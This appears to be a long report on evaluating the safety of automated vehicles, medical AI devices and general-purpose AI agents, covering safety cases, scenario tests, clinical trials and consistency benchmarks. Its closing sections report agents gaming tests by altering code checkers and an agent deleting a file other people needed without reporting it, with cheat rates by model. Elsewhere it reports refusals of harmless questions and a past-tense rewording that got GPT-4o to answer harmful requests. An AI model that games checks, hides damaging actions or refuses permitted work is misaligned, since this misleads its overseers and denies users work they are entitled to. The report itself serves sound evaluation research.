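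Safety cases also suit automated vehicles because the vehicles differ in their sensors, software and operating domains. A slow shuttle on a university campus and a lorry on a motorway need different evidence, and a safety case lets each company choose evidence that suits its vehicle. The format also works in different legal systems. An authority can review the safety case before sale under type approval, or a regulator can ask for it after sale where companies certify themselves.

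This flexibility has a drawback when the software is hard to divide into parts. The small safety case above depends on testing detection, prediction and braking separately. In an *end-to-end* system, one AI model does everything from interpreting the camera images to choosing how to drive, so engineers may have no separate detection result to test. Japan raised the issue of such systems' opacity in October 2026 and proposed that the working group consider specific requirements for them.

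General-purpose AI models present a more basic difficulty because a safety case needs a stated use. Khlaaf argues that the risks of these models are intractable to evaluate without a defined operating domain, because the models have too many possible applications. She proposes defining an operating domain for each application. A developer could then write a safety case for a chatbot that helps nurses find hospital procedures, but that safety case would not cover a bank's use of the same model.

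### Makers who judge their own products

A company that writes a safety case has a financial interest in its conclusion. Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, supports safety cases but warned NHTSA in February that they could become "unreviewed self-attestations", leaving the company alone to decide whether its car was safe enough for public roads. It wants the agency to assess the claims itself, require independent experts to do so, or find another adequate check. The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators (AAMVA, 2026) also asks for independent review, along with published summaries and regular updates.

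A company can defend writing its own safety case on the grounds that it knows its system best and that putting its reasoning in writing gives others something to check. Under Regulation 185, the authority reviews the safety case before approving the vehicle. The draft global text also called for an independent review, though the Alliance points out that it left open whether the reviewer must come from outside the company. The Alliance would allow an internal reviewer from a separate part of the organisation, partly to protect trade secrets, but that would not satisfy Consumer Reports. The objection is strongest in the United States because no authority there has to approve the car first.

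A good safety case records the weaknesses the company knows about, and American courts can order companies to hand over such documents. The Alliance asks that internal safety analyses not be used as admissions in lawsuits. Companies would obviously benefit from that protection, but without it, their lawyers may press engineers to write less candidly.

### Assessors who may lack the means

The Alliance also argues that no country has the technical capacity to assess safety cases in the depth envisaged in the draft. It has a reason to stress this point because it opposes pre-sale review in the United States. But British officials have found practical problems too. In a September 2026 paper, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), they identify requirements in Regulation 185 that have no matching assessment instructions, and instructions that match no requirement.

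Draft guidance on how to structure and assess a safety case went to WP.29 in November 2026. Regulators and companies had started holding workshops the month before to compare how they apply the rules. Regulation 185 also addresses the competence of approval authorities. When Switzerland asked whether this applied to authorities that only accept another country's approval, Britain answered that it applied only to authorities that grant approvals.

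That answer is sensible because repeating the same review in every country would be wasteful. But it also means that a car could reach the roads of many countries after one weak review, and a company may be able to choose where it applies.

### A standard without a number

Consumer Reports and the carmakers both complain that the "competent and careful" standard gives no way to measure compliance. Consumer Reports wants objective criteria that a company can certify against and NHTSA can check. The Alliance, the carmakers' group, wants to rely for now on the absence of unreasonable risk while developing measurable criteria for particular traffic situations. But unreasonable risk has no numerical threshold either, as the American cases on wheels and carburettors showed.

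Regulators would still need to use judgement if they set a maximum death rate, because a company could hardly drive enough miles before approval to show that its cars met it. A safety case can include numbers where they are practical, such as the stopping distance and the rate of late detections, and the authority can reject any that are too weak. The disadvantage is that two authorities may accept different numbers for similar cars.

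Monitoring can test these judgements later, but only if the reports are good enough. Consumer Reports asks that companies report how many miles they drive with the system engaged. To check the pedestrian claim, a regulator would also want to know how many pedestrians the cars encountered at night, which is harder to count.

### Whether safety cases catch errors

The best-known evidence that a safety case can fail comes from the Nimrod, a British military surveillance plane. In September 2006, a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people aboard died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had recently prepared a safety case for the plane. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, reported in 2009 that the safety case contained serious errors and had missed the danger. People involved had assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown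 for more than 30 years, so the work became a paperwork exercise.

Haddon-Cave criticised QinetiQ, the outside company that had served as independent adviser, for failing to do that job properly. Independent review may therefore not solve the problem of self-interest. However, he concluded that a careful safety case would have revealed the fire risk and prevented the loss. He recommended keeping the method but shortening the documents and renaming them "risk cases".

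Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in 2011 that having to show that a system is safe encourages this kind of mistake, because people tend to look for evidence that it is. She proposed that they look instead for ways it could be unsafe. For the pedestrian claim, that would mean starting with the parked van and the wet road.

One accident cannot show how often safety cases fail. Public records are also skewed towards failures, because engineers usually fix the errors they find while writing a safety case without anyone outside the company hearing of them, whereas an error they miss may lead to an inquiry. A fairer test would be to plant known errors in a set of safety cases and count how many the reviewers find.

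## Tests before release: driving scenarios and clinical studies

Before a product goes on sale, the most direct evidence its safety case can include comes from watching it work. Carmakers and regulators stage traffic situations and see how the car responds. Makers of medical tools usually test them on the records of past patients whose diagnoses are known. Less often, they compare patients whose doctors use the tool with patients whose doctors do not.

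### Building a driving scenario

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the European Union's tests for driverless vehicles. It covers vehicles that carry people or goods within a set area or along a set route, and cars that park themselves. Like the newer UN rules, it requires a safety argument and an audited safety management system, but it also sets numerical requirements for particular situations.

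A test begins as a situation described in words, such as a pedestrian crossing in front of the car. Engineers choose the parameters that matter, such as the speeds of the car and the pedestrian, the light and the curve of the road, and give each a range. They then pick one value from each range to get a test to run on a track. The test also needs a pass criterion. Here, the car must avoid a collision at any speed up to 60 km/h if the pedestrian is in plain view and crosses at no more than 5 km/h, a walking pace.

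If something hides the pedestrian until the last moment, the car can hit them and still pass the test, as long as it slows by at least 20 km/h before the impact. The car in the earlier parked-van example slowed only from 50 km/h to about 35 km/h, so it would fail. If it reacted in a third of a second instead of half a second, it would hit the pedestrian at just under 30 km/h and pass. The result depends heavily on how far ahead the hidden pedestrian appears, which the regulation does not specify. At 5 metres, no car doing 50 km/h could brake in time to pass. The regulation refers testers to the scenarios of Euro NCAP, a European consumer crash-test programme, for guidance.

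For a vehicle that cuts in ahead, the criterion is a formula. The car must avoid a collision if the time to collision, meaning the time until impact if neither vehicle changed speed, is more than

*T* = *v* / (2*b*) + *r* + *s*/2

where *v* is the difference in speed, *b* is the car's braking deceleration, *r* is the time it takes to start braking and *s* is the time the brakes take to reach full force. The regulation sets *b* at 6 metres per second squared, *r* at 0.1 seconds and *s* at 0.3 seconds. If the other vehicle is 30 km/h slower, *T* is 0.94 seconds, which at that closing speed is a gap of about 8 metres. With a shorter gap, the regulation accepts that a collision may be unavoidable.

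A shuttle with standing passengers cannot brake at the full rate without throwing them to the floor, so the European Commission assumes a deceleration of only 2.4 metres per second squared when another vehicle cuts in. This doubles the gap at which the shuttle must avoid a collision, to about 16 metres. For pedestrians, the shuttle must brake at the full rate, even if its passengers fall.

If these were the only tests, a car that braked hard for everything would do very well. Another test therefore puts a harmless object in the lane, such as a manhole cover or a small branch, and the car fails if it makes an emergency stop.

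### Track, road and simulator

The approval authority must carry out or witness a minimum set of physical tests. Testers stage crossing pedestrians, blocked lanes and sudden cut-ins on a track, where they can use dummies. Junctions, roundabouts, roadworks and police officers directing traffic are harder to reproduce, so testers assess them on public roads. They also feed the car false signals to simulate a broken component.

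The authority chooses the combination of test parameters, so the manufacturer knows that a pedestrian will cross, but not at what speed or on what curve. A track crew can try only a few combinations. Five parameters with ten values each make 100,000 combinations, which would take a crew running 20 tests a day almost 14 years. A simulator can cover far more, including situations too dangerous to stage. The regulation allows simulation as supporting evidence, but not as a substitute for the required physical tests.

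It does not specify how many times a test must be repeated, which matters for systems that behave differently from one run to the next. A car that hits the dummy one time in ten has a 90% chance of passing a single run. Thirty successful runs would show, with 95% confidence, only that the car fails no more than about one time in ten.

Staged tests also cannot show that a vehicle meets an overall limit on deaths. In a footnote, the European Commission suggests a target of one death per 10 million hours of operation. By the formula for failure-free trials, confirming this takes 30 million hours without a death. According to the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), the EU scheme for driverless vehicles has allowed at most 1,500 registrations of each type a year. Running day and night, 1,500 vehicles would take more than two years to reach 30 million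 hours. The tests check whether the vehicle has certain skills, and the manufacturer has to argue that those skills are enough.

The 2026 regulation lifted the cap for automated valet parking only. Car parks are a much narrower operating domain than streets, so the tests can be stricter. The car may go no faster than 30 km/h and must avoid colliding with anything in its path. Testers place the "smallest relevant object" in up to eight positions, including behind a curve and just beyond the top of a ramp. The manufacturer specifies this object, which the regulation defines as the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect. This is a weakness, because a company whose system missed crawling toddlers could in principle name a standing child and pass. An attentive authority would presumably object, and it can ask for extra scenarios.

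### Checking the simulator

A pass in simulation means little if the simulated car behaves differently from the real one. The European Commission therefore requires the manufacturer to compare the two on measures such as when the system detects an object and when it starts to brake. The manufacturer also has to justify how large a difference it tolerates. For example, the difference would be 0.4 metres if the real car stopped 3.0 metres short of a dummy on average and the simulated car stopped 3.4 metres short.

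It must also vary the simulator's inputs, such as tyre grip or sensor noise, to find out which affect the result most. It uses these findings to estimate how far off the simulated results could be and adds a safety margin. If the stopping position is uncertain by half a metre, a simulated stop 30 centimetres short of a pedestrian should not count as a pass.

Simulating other drivers is a separate problem. In *open-loop* testing, engineers play the driving software a recording of real traffic, which its decisions cannot change. This is a reasonable way to check whether the software detects a cyclist. But if the software brakes earlier than the original driver did, a van behind it will keep its recorded speed. In *closed-loop* testing, the simulated van can slow down, but the result depends on how realistic the model of its driver is.

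The simulator is most useful for situations that engineers cannot stage, but these also have no physical tests to compare it against. The regulation requires the comparison scenarios to be sufficient for the simulator to perform the same way in other scenarios, but nobody can verify this directly. Verification is even harder with cameras, because simulated rain may look convincing to a person but differ from real rain in ways that affect a neural network. The authority reviews the manufacturer's documents and may run its own physical tests, which is probably the best safeguard available.

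### NHTSA's plan for competency tests

The United States has no equivalent tests for how an automated car drives. NHTSA's June 2026 proposal, for example, would drop the requirement for a brake pedal in vehicles that no human will ever drive, but keep the existing limits on stopping distance. Those limits cover how far a car travels once the brakes are applied. NHTSA treats whether the system brakes when it should as a separate question, according to the law firm Covington (2026).

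In its *Framework for Automated Driving System Safety* (2020), NHTSA asked the public how to objectively define and assess the safety of automated driving. A later proposal, AV STEP, would have created a voluntary national programme, but NHTSA withdrew it in June 2026. Covington notes that industry comments suggested few companies would join, while safety advocates doubted that a voluntary programme would be enough.

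NHTSA now plans a rule based on "behavioral competencies", driving skills such as changing lanes or responding to an object in the road. The federal regulatory agenda, published by the Office of Management and Budget, lists the project as 2127-AM99. NHTSA expects to identify the competencies, design tests that are "objective, practicable, and repeatable", and find measures that predict and track safety outcomes for each skill.

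NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, wants to finish the rule before the president's term ends in January 2029, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). That is ambitious, since the agenda lists the project at the pre-rule stage. NHTSA planned to publish an advance notice, which only asks for comments, in October 2026, but did not appear to have done so by early December. After the notice, it would still have to propose specific tests, take comments again and issue a final rule. According to GlobalAutoRegs, NHTSA also told a UN working group in October that its updated voluntary guidance might include a chapter on competencies.

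### The argument over fixed tests

Morrison favours fixed tests mainly because they let a manufacturer "know with certainty whether or not the vehicle meets the requirements", which matters especially where companies certify their own cars. Fixed tests also make cars comparable, whereas two safety cases may use different evidence and assumptions. An authority with few specialists can run a track test more easily than it can judge a long argument about a neural network.

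American law also requires federal vehicle standards to be objective. In 1972, a federal appeals court sent part of a crash-protection standard back to NHTSA because the agency had not specified the test dummy precisely enough. The court said that repeating a compliance test under identical conditions should give identical results. Identical results will be hard to get from some driving software. According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary, Japan's October paper on end-to-end systems lists reproducibility among their problems. A car might stop for a dummy in nine runs and hit it in the tenth. A regulator could respond by requiring a minimum success rate, but a court might then have to decide whether that was objective enough.

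Crash testing provides good evidence for the objection that companies design for the test. In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group funded by insurers, began testing crashes in which only the front corner on the driver's side hits an obstacle. Carmakers strengthened their cars, many of which earned good ratings. In 2016 the institute ran the same crash on the passenger side of seven small sport utility vehicles that had good driver-side ratings. Only one did equally well, so the driver-side test had improved safety mostly for drivers.

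Software is even easier than steel to tailor to a known test. European regulators address this by publishing the criterion for a whole range of conditions and letting the authority choose the values on the day of the test. A company can check its car across the range beforehand, so it keeps most of the certainty Morrison wants. Tuning the car to a single case becomes pointless, but a company can still concentrate on the kinds of situation in the list.

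Rare situations are a bigger problem. The EU's minimum tests use cars, motorcycles, bicycles, pedestrians and obstacles as targets. None requires an articulated bus, like the one a robotaxi drove into. An authority could add one, but only if someone anticipated the need. Regulators will tend to write tests for failures that have already happened, and Claims Journal links the American effort to robotaxis that drove through construction zones at speed and failed to stop for school buses.

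Fixed tests are not enough on their own, but they are still useful. Stopping for a school bus is an ordinary part of driving, and regulators should be able to keep a car that cannot do it reliably off the road without a long safety argument. Such tests work best as a minimum that every car must meet.

### What the FDA asks for before marketing

Medical regulators must also choose between checking a product against a standard and studying what it does for patients. The FDA asks for more evidence as the risk rises. According to the Congressional Research Service's briefing for members of Congress, *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), makers of high-risk devices must develop clinical evidence to support approval. But most AI tools count as moderate risk and reach the market through a less demanding route called 510(k) clearance.

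Under 510(k), a company shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market, called the predicate. Suppose a company has new software that marks suspicious nodules on lung scans. It names an older nodule finder as the predicate, shows that the two have the same intended use, and explains how the technology differs. It then tests the software on past scans to show that it performs about as well as the predicate. The FDA may also want a reader study, in which radiologists read the same scans with and without the software. These tests usually don't affect any patient's care. If a low-risk or moderate-risk device has no suitable predicate, the company can ask for a "de novo" classification.

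The FDA had authorised about 1,450 AI devices by June 2026, most of them in radiology, cardiology and neurology. The Congressional Research Service notes that none appeared to use generative AI, although the FDA had given one patient-facing generative AI application a "breakthrough" designation in March.

Clearance by similarity saves companies from repeating trials to answer questions that others have settled. But small differences can add up, because a cleared device can become the predicate for the next one. Suppose the first tool finds 90% of nodules, and reviewers accept a successor as equivalent if it finds no more than two percentage points fewer. After five successors, a tool that finds 80% could be on sale even though every successor passed its comparison. The rule permits this, but it isn't what usually happens, because newer tools are often better than their predicates and a reviewer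 may well notice the decline.

In 2023, Muehlematter, Bluethgen and Vokinger traced the predicates of cleared AI devices and found that more than a third of the devices descended from products without AI or machine learning. The records of those predicates provide little information about how a learned system fails.

### Sensitivity, specificity and how common the disease is

The performance tests mostly report *sensitivity*, the share of ill patients whom the tool flags, and *specificity*, the share of healthy patients whom it does not flag. For cars, the pedestrian tests check something like sensitivity, and the manhole-cover test checks something like specificity. A company can always raise one by moving the threshold for an alarm, but this lowers the other.

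To measure an AI system's sensitivity and specificity, researchers need to know who was really ill. For cancer, they typically use biopsy results for patients who had biopsies and a year or more of follow-up for the rest. They also need enough ill patients. Estimating a sensitivity of about 90% to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about 140 cancers. In a screening programme where eight women in 1,000 have cancer, that means testing about 17,500 women. Developers often avoid needing so many by assembling a test set with a much higher proportion of cancers than a clinic would see.

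Such a set can give a fair estimate of sensitivity and specificity if its patients resemble those in the clinic. But it cannot directly show how many of the tool's alarms will be right, because that also depends on the *prevalence*, the share of patients who have the disease. If sensitivity is *s*, specificity is *c* and prevalence is *p*, the share of alarms that are right is

*sp* / [*sp* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *p*)]

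Consider a tool with a sensitivity and a specificity of 90%, used on 1,000 patients in two different clinics:

| | 10% of patients are ill | 1% of patients are ill |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients | 100 | 10 |
| Correct alarms | 90 | 9 |
| False alarms | 90 | 99 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 50% | 8% |
| Ill patients missed | 10 | 1 |

The tool is equally accurate in both clinics, but eleven of every twelve alarms in the second are false. Doctors there may reasonably start to ignore them. If a label states only sensitivity and specificity, each hospital has to work out the share of false alarms itself.

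### A test on old scans

In 2020 Scott McKinney and colleagues published a test of the usual kind, in which an early Google AI system read past breast screenings of about 26,000 British and 3,000 American women. The system's false-alarm rate was lower than the original doctors' by 1.2 percentage points in Britain and 5.7 points in the United States. The share of cancers it missed was also lower, by 2.7 and 9.4 points respectively.

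A retrospective test like this is one of the best ways to screen out bad products. It is quick, puts no patient at risk, and can cover far more people than most trials. It also makes systems easy to compare, because researchers can run several on the same images.

Historical records are an imperfect standard for judging the AI, though, because doctors ordered biopsies mainly for women whose scans looked suspicious to them. If the AI flags a small tumour that those doctors missed and that stays hidden throughout the follow-up, the test counts a correct alarm as a false one. Old images also can't show how a radiologist would respond to the AI's advice, or how a new scanner would affect its scores. The London trial of Google's system showed that a threshold set on older data can produce far too many call-backs in a working clinic.

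In September 2025, the FDA asked for public comment on how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use, a request the Congressional Research Service also describes. The agency wrote that developers evaluate many AI devices mainly through retrospective tests or static benchmarks, which give a baseline, but whose design does not allow them to predict how a device will behave in changing, real-world conditions. The FDA itself clears many devices on this kind of evidence.

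### The Epic sepsis model at an outside hospital

Testing a tool at a hospital that had no part in developing it removes one source of false confidence. The best-known example involves a model from Epic, a large American supplier of hospital record systems. The model used patients' records to calculate their risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors need to treat quickly. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it before anyone outside the company had published a large test of its accuracy.

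Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested a sepsis prediction model in 2021, using data from 38,455 hospital stays. At the threshold their hospital used, the model raised an alarm in 6,971 of the stays. It caught 843 of the 2,552 cases of sepsis and missed the other 1,709, a sensitivity of 33%. Only 12% of the stays with an alarm involved sepsis.

The researchers also calculated how often the model gave a higher score to a patient who developed sepsis than to one who did not. Epic reported a figure between 76% and 83% in its documents, but the researchers found 63% at Michigan. Random scoring would give 50%. Differences in how common sepsis was cannot explain the gap, because they do not affect this measure. Epic replied that the researchers had left out the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. That is a fair objection to the threshold they chose, but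 the 63% figure would be the same at any threshold.

In 2022 the health news site STAT reported that Epic had overhauled its sepsis model. The company changed its definition of when sepsis begins, made the model rely less on doctors' orders for antibiotics, and advised hospitals to train the new version on their own patients' data. The earlier reliance on antibiotic orders helps explain the original problem, because doctors who order antibiotics often suspect an infection already. A model that uses those orders can therefore look accurate without giving doctors new information.

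A later Michigan study measured this effect. The original model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time when the researchers counted predictions from the whole hospital stay, but it did about as well as a coin toss when they counted only those made before a doctor had ordered a blood culture, a common test for infection. An external test can therefore also mislead if it counts predictions that arrive too late to help.

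The Epic model had not gone through FDA review. Under US law, some software that supports clinical decisions is not a medical device, provided, among other things, that a professional can independently review the basis for its recommendations. In April 2024 the FDA authorised an AI sepsis tool from another company, Prenosis, through the de novo route. The Epic case is good evidence that a hospital should test a model on its own patients, but it does not show how well FDA review works.

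### The Swedish mammography trial

Neither of these designs shows whether patients do better when doctors use the tool. A randomised trial can show this because chance decides who gets the tool, so the two groups should otherwise be alike.

The MASAI trial, led by Kristina Lång of Lund University, assigned about 106,000 Swedish women to one of two kinds of breast screening between April 2021 and December 2022. In the standard group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other group, a commercial system called Transpara scored each examination for risk. One radiologist read most of the examinations and two read those with the highest scores, with the AI's marks to help them. *The Lancet* published the final results in January 2026.

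| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers found between screenings | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial's main measure was the number of *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one is due. They tend to be more dangerous than cancers found at screening. The researchers decided beforehand to accept AI-supported screening if the rate was at most 20% higher than with standard reading. It was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. This met the criterion but did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers. Radiologists in the AI group also did 44% fewer readings.

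Specificity matters as much as sensitivity because fewer than 1% of the women had cancer. With a specificity of 90%, the clinics would have called back more than 5,000 healthy women in the AI group. The actual specificity was 98.5%, so they called back about 800, and roughly three in ten of all call-backs led to a cancer diagnosis.

The increase in sensitivity is hard to interpret because the AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the other 65 would probably have been found at the next screening, and finding them earlier may or may not have changed the treatment. Others may have grown too slowly to ever cause harm, in which case finding them led to unnecessary treatment. The trial did not measure whether fewer women died.

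MASAI is still much stronger evidence than a test on old images, because it covered the whole screening process, including what radiologists did with the AI's advice. But it tested one product in one part of Sweden with experienced radiologists, so its results may not hold for another company's system or for a clinic where the second reader is a trainee. It also wasn't a test before release, since Transpara was already on sale when the trial began. The final results appeared almost five years after the first women took part, and a maker could replace its software several times in that period.

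## Experiments on the consistency of general-purpose AI models

Researchers could run the Swedish trial because a mammography tool does only one task. A general-purpose AI model can do tasks as different as drafting a letter and issuing a refund, so no single trial can cover its uses. Developers mostly test these models on *benchmarks*, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks, and publish the share each model gets right. That share doesn't measure whether a model will get the same task right every time, which a company needs to know once nobody is checking the model's work.

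### Ways to test consistency

The simplest experiment is to give a model the same task several times. Most models pick their words with some randomness, which experimenters can turn off. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* reports that repeated runs still differed when researchers did this wherever a model allowed it. One possible cause is that a busy server groups requests differently from moment to moment, which slightly changes the rounding in the model's arithmetic.

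Experimenters can also reword the task while keeping its meaning, for example by replacing "cancel my subscription" with "end my plan". Even formatting can affect results. In 2023, Melanie Sclar and colleagues changed only details such as spacing and punctuation in their prompts, and one model's accuracy shifted by up to 76 percentage points. Rewording can also change whether a model refuses a request. Andriushchenko and Flammarion reported in 2024 that OpenAI's GPT-4o answered about 1% of a set of harmful requests when asked directly. It answered 88% when they asked how people used to do these things and allowed 20 attempts at each request, though some of the increase came from the extra attempts. The models in both studies are now old.

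Another type of experiment changes details that should not affect the answer, for example by renaming the people in an arithmetic problem or adding an irrelevant fact. Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple added irrelevant facts to such problems in 2024, and the accuracy of the models they tested fell by up to 65%.

Finally, experimenters can make the task longer. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of software tasks by how long they take a skilled person. In 2025 it found that the tasks a model completed 80% of the time were about a fifth as long as those it completed 50% of the time.

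### Average accuracy and consistent accuracy

*Average accuracy* is the share of all attempts that succeed. *Consistent accuracy* is the share of tasks on which a model succeeds in all of a fixed number of attempts. If a model succeeds at a task with probability *p*, and its attempts are independent, it succeeds in all *k* attempts with probability *p*ᵏ.

Suppose two agents each have an average accuracy of 90% on 100 tasks. Agent A always succeeds at 90 of them and always fails at the other ten. Agent B succeeds at each task nine times in ten.

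| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Tasks with four successes out of four | 90% | 66% |
| Tasks with ten successes out of ten | 90% | 35% |
| Tasks with at least one success in ten | 90% | Almost 100% |

Repeating tasks wouldn't make Agent A more accurate, but a company can learn which ten tasks not to give it. The company can't avoid Agent B's errors that way, but it could run each task three times and take the majority answer, which would be right about 97% of the time.

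The same arithmetic applies to a task with many steps. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of completing 100 independent steps without a mistake. To raise that chance to 90%, it would have to get each step right about 99.9% of the time.

This calculation overstates how often an agent fails if it can correct its own mistakes. An agent that corrects nine out of ten mistakes lowers its effective failure rate per step from 1% to 0.1% and completes 90% of the tasks. The risk per step also varies from task to task. If every minute of work carried the same risk of failure, the tasks that the models METR tested completed 80% of the time would have been about a third as long as those they completed half the time. They were a fifth as long, which suggests that some tasks are much harder than others of the same length.

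### Humanity's First Exam

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) combined repetition with rewording. (This is a different Kelly from the one who tested the mammography system.) They wrote 544 questions that should be easy for people, such as how many of the front coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four. Those in a family share the same logic but differ in names, clause order or picture layout.

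The researchers asked 18 models each question six times. For each family of four questions, they then estimated the probability that a model would answer every question correctly four times, giving 16 correct answers in total. The estimate is strict, since a question that a model answered correctly five times out of six counts as only one third, because four answers chosen at random from the six would all be correct a third of the time.

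| Model | Correct on one try | All 16 answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

The best five models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but averaged only 86% by a stricter measure that required every answer to be right. Small differences between models were also larger by this measure. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try and 29.4 points behind when every answer had to be right.

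The models did better than they would have if their failures were independent. If GPT-6.2 Astra had a 2.2% chance of failing on every attempt at every question, it would get 16 in a row right 70% of the time. It did so 92% of the time because most of its failures fell on a few questions that it nearly always got wrong. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model failed on all six tries, and the other half came from questions on which its answers varied.

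A model that failed one question in a family usually answered the other three correctly, so it rarely lacked the skill altogether. Different models also tended to fail the same question. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, and there were few failures on the other three. This makes it harder for a company to catch one model's mistakes by having a rival's model check its work.

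About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading a picture, most often by misjudging a position or direction or by miscounting objects. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high reasoning effort increased its consistent accuracy from 55% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 67% to 70% on visual tasks. Claude Fable 5.2, itself one of the models tested, classified the errors by cause. A second AI judge put the visual share at 72%.

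Some failures came from refusals rather than a lack of ability. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer harmless questions in 1.6% of runs. Counting those refusals as correct would have raised its score from 63.0% to 67.4%.

### What the exam's 86% means

The researchers kept a question only if at least one of a small panel of earlier models had failed it. The exam therefore concentrates on known weaknesses, and the 86% figure does not estimate how models handle everyday questions. Most of the 18 models came out after the researchers finished writing the questions, which makes it less likely that the selection favoured or penalised particular models.

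The exam results are also weaker evidence than they seem that people are more dependable. Four people, working without calculators or other tools, tried the original question in each family. They gave the right answer 91% of the time, and all four were right on 63% of these questions. The top five models were right four times out of four on 94% to 98% of all the questions. The comparison isn't exact, because each person answered each question only once and the human answers cover only a quarter of the exam. But it suggests that the best models already make fewer slips than a person working unaided, even on questions chosen to trip models up.

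The models made mistakes on tasks where people would be less likely to expect them. They were almost perfect on logic, where people did worst, but poor at counting objects, which people did well. A supervisor who judges a model by human standards may therefore check the wrong parts of its work.

Six tries per question are also too few to certify any particular answer. By the formula for failure-free trials, six correct answers in a row rule out only failure rates above about 39%. The exam can measure a model's average consistency across hundreds of questions, but a hospital that relies on one task would have to test that task many more times.

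### Agents over repeated runs

An agent has more ways to be inconsistent than a model that only answers questions, because it also chooses which actions to take and in what order. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* covers 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The researchers used 165 tasks that involve browsing the web and handling files, and 26 in which the agent serves airline customers and can change bookings or issue refunds. They ran each task five times, tried five rewordings, deliberately made tools fail with a probability of 20%, and altered the format of the data the tools returned.

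One study scored robustness by dividing an agent's accuracy after a change by its accuracy before. For example, an agent whose success rate falls from 80% to 60% when the instructions are reworded scores 0.75. Most models coped well with broken tools and new data formats, but some were much more sensitive to rewording than others. Some agents may have handled broken tools better than reworded instructions because the tool failures were fairly easy. The researchers acknowledge that they tested only some of the changes an agent meets in practice.

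Agents tended to take similar kinds of actions from one run to the next, but in a different order. This makes the agents harder to audit, because an inspector who has approved one sequence of actions may see another the next day. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can do a task in more ways.

The researchers' main conclusion is that two years of large gains in accuracy brought only small gains in reliability. Their definition of reliability may partly explain this. Because their consistency score ignores competence, an agent that improves from succeeding in one run out of ten to nine out of ten gets the same score before and after. Yet its chance of succeeding five times in a row rises from 0.001% to 59%, which most customers would call a great improvement in reliability. A company deciding whether to use an agent needs to know that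 chance. The newest models in the study, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, are also older than the leading models in Google's exam.

The researchers kept rule-breaking out of the overall score because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a disaster in the remaining 1% can still have a good average. In the airline tasks, the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount. The newest models broke the rules much less often, and serious violations were rare.

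The benchmark was also unreliable. The researchers dropped 24 of the 50 airline tasks in the original version because they contained errors such as wrong answer keys. If the key is wrong, an agent that confidently gives the right answer looks overconfident.

### Cheating on the test

Agents can also pass a test without doing the task, which AI researchers call *reward hacking*. For example, a programming agent may alter the program that checks its code. If the checker records a pass, both average and consistent accuracy go up, and the agent appears more dependable than it is. NIST, the American standards institute, warns that this is a particular problem with agents because the ability to run code gives them many unintended ways to satisfy a scoring program.

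Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026, compares how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks. Its main figure is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it.

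GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs, while Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. Eastmoney's *AI 作弊率测试出炉* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gemini 3.8 Flash, the worst model, therefore cheated about 80 times as often on these tasks as GPT-6.2 Astra.

The order near the top is much less certain. Claude Opus 5.5 had a measured rate of 4.1%, for which Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8%. Because there are only 25 scenarios, a few that happen to suit a model can change its score considerably, even if the testers repeat each one many times. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself and keeps the test items secret so that developers cannot train on them, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

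In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) tested 13 models on multi-step tasks that offered a tempting shortcut, such as skipping a check. Models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks cheated more on harder versions. Thaman suggests that training suppresses cheating only while an honest solution is within reach. Thaman also found that simple precautions in the test environment cut the cheating rate by 88%, from about 6.5% to 0.8%, without making the agents less successful. Some of the cheating therefore depends on the agent's surroundings, which a company can change more easily than the model.

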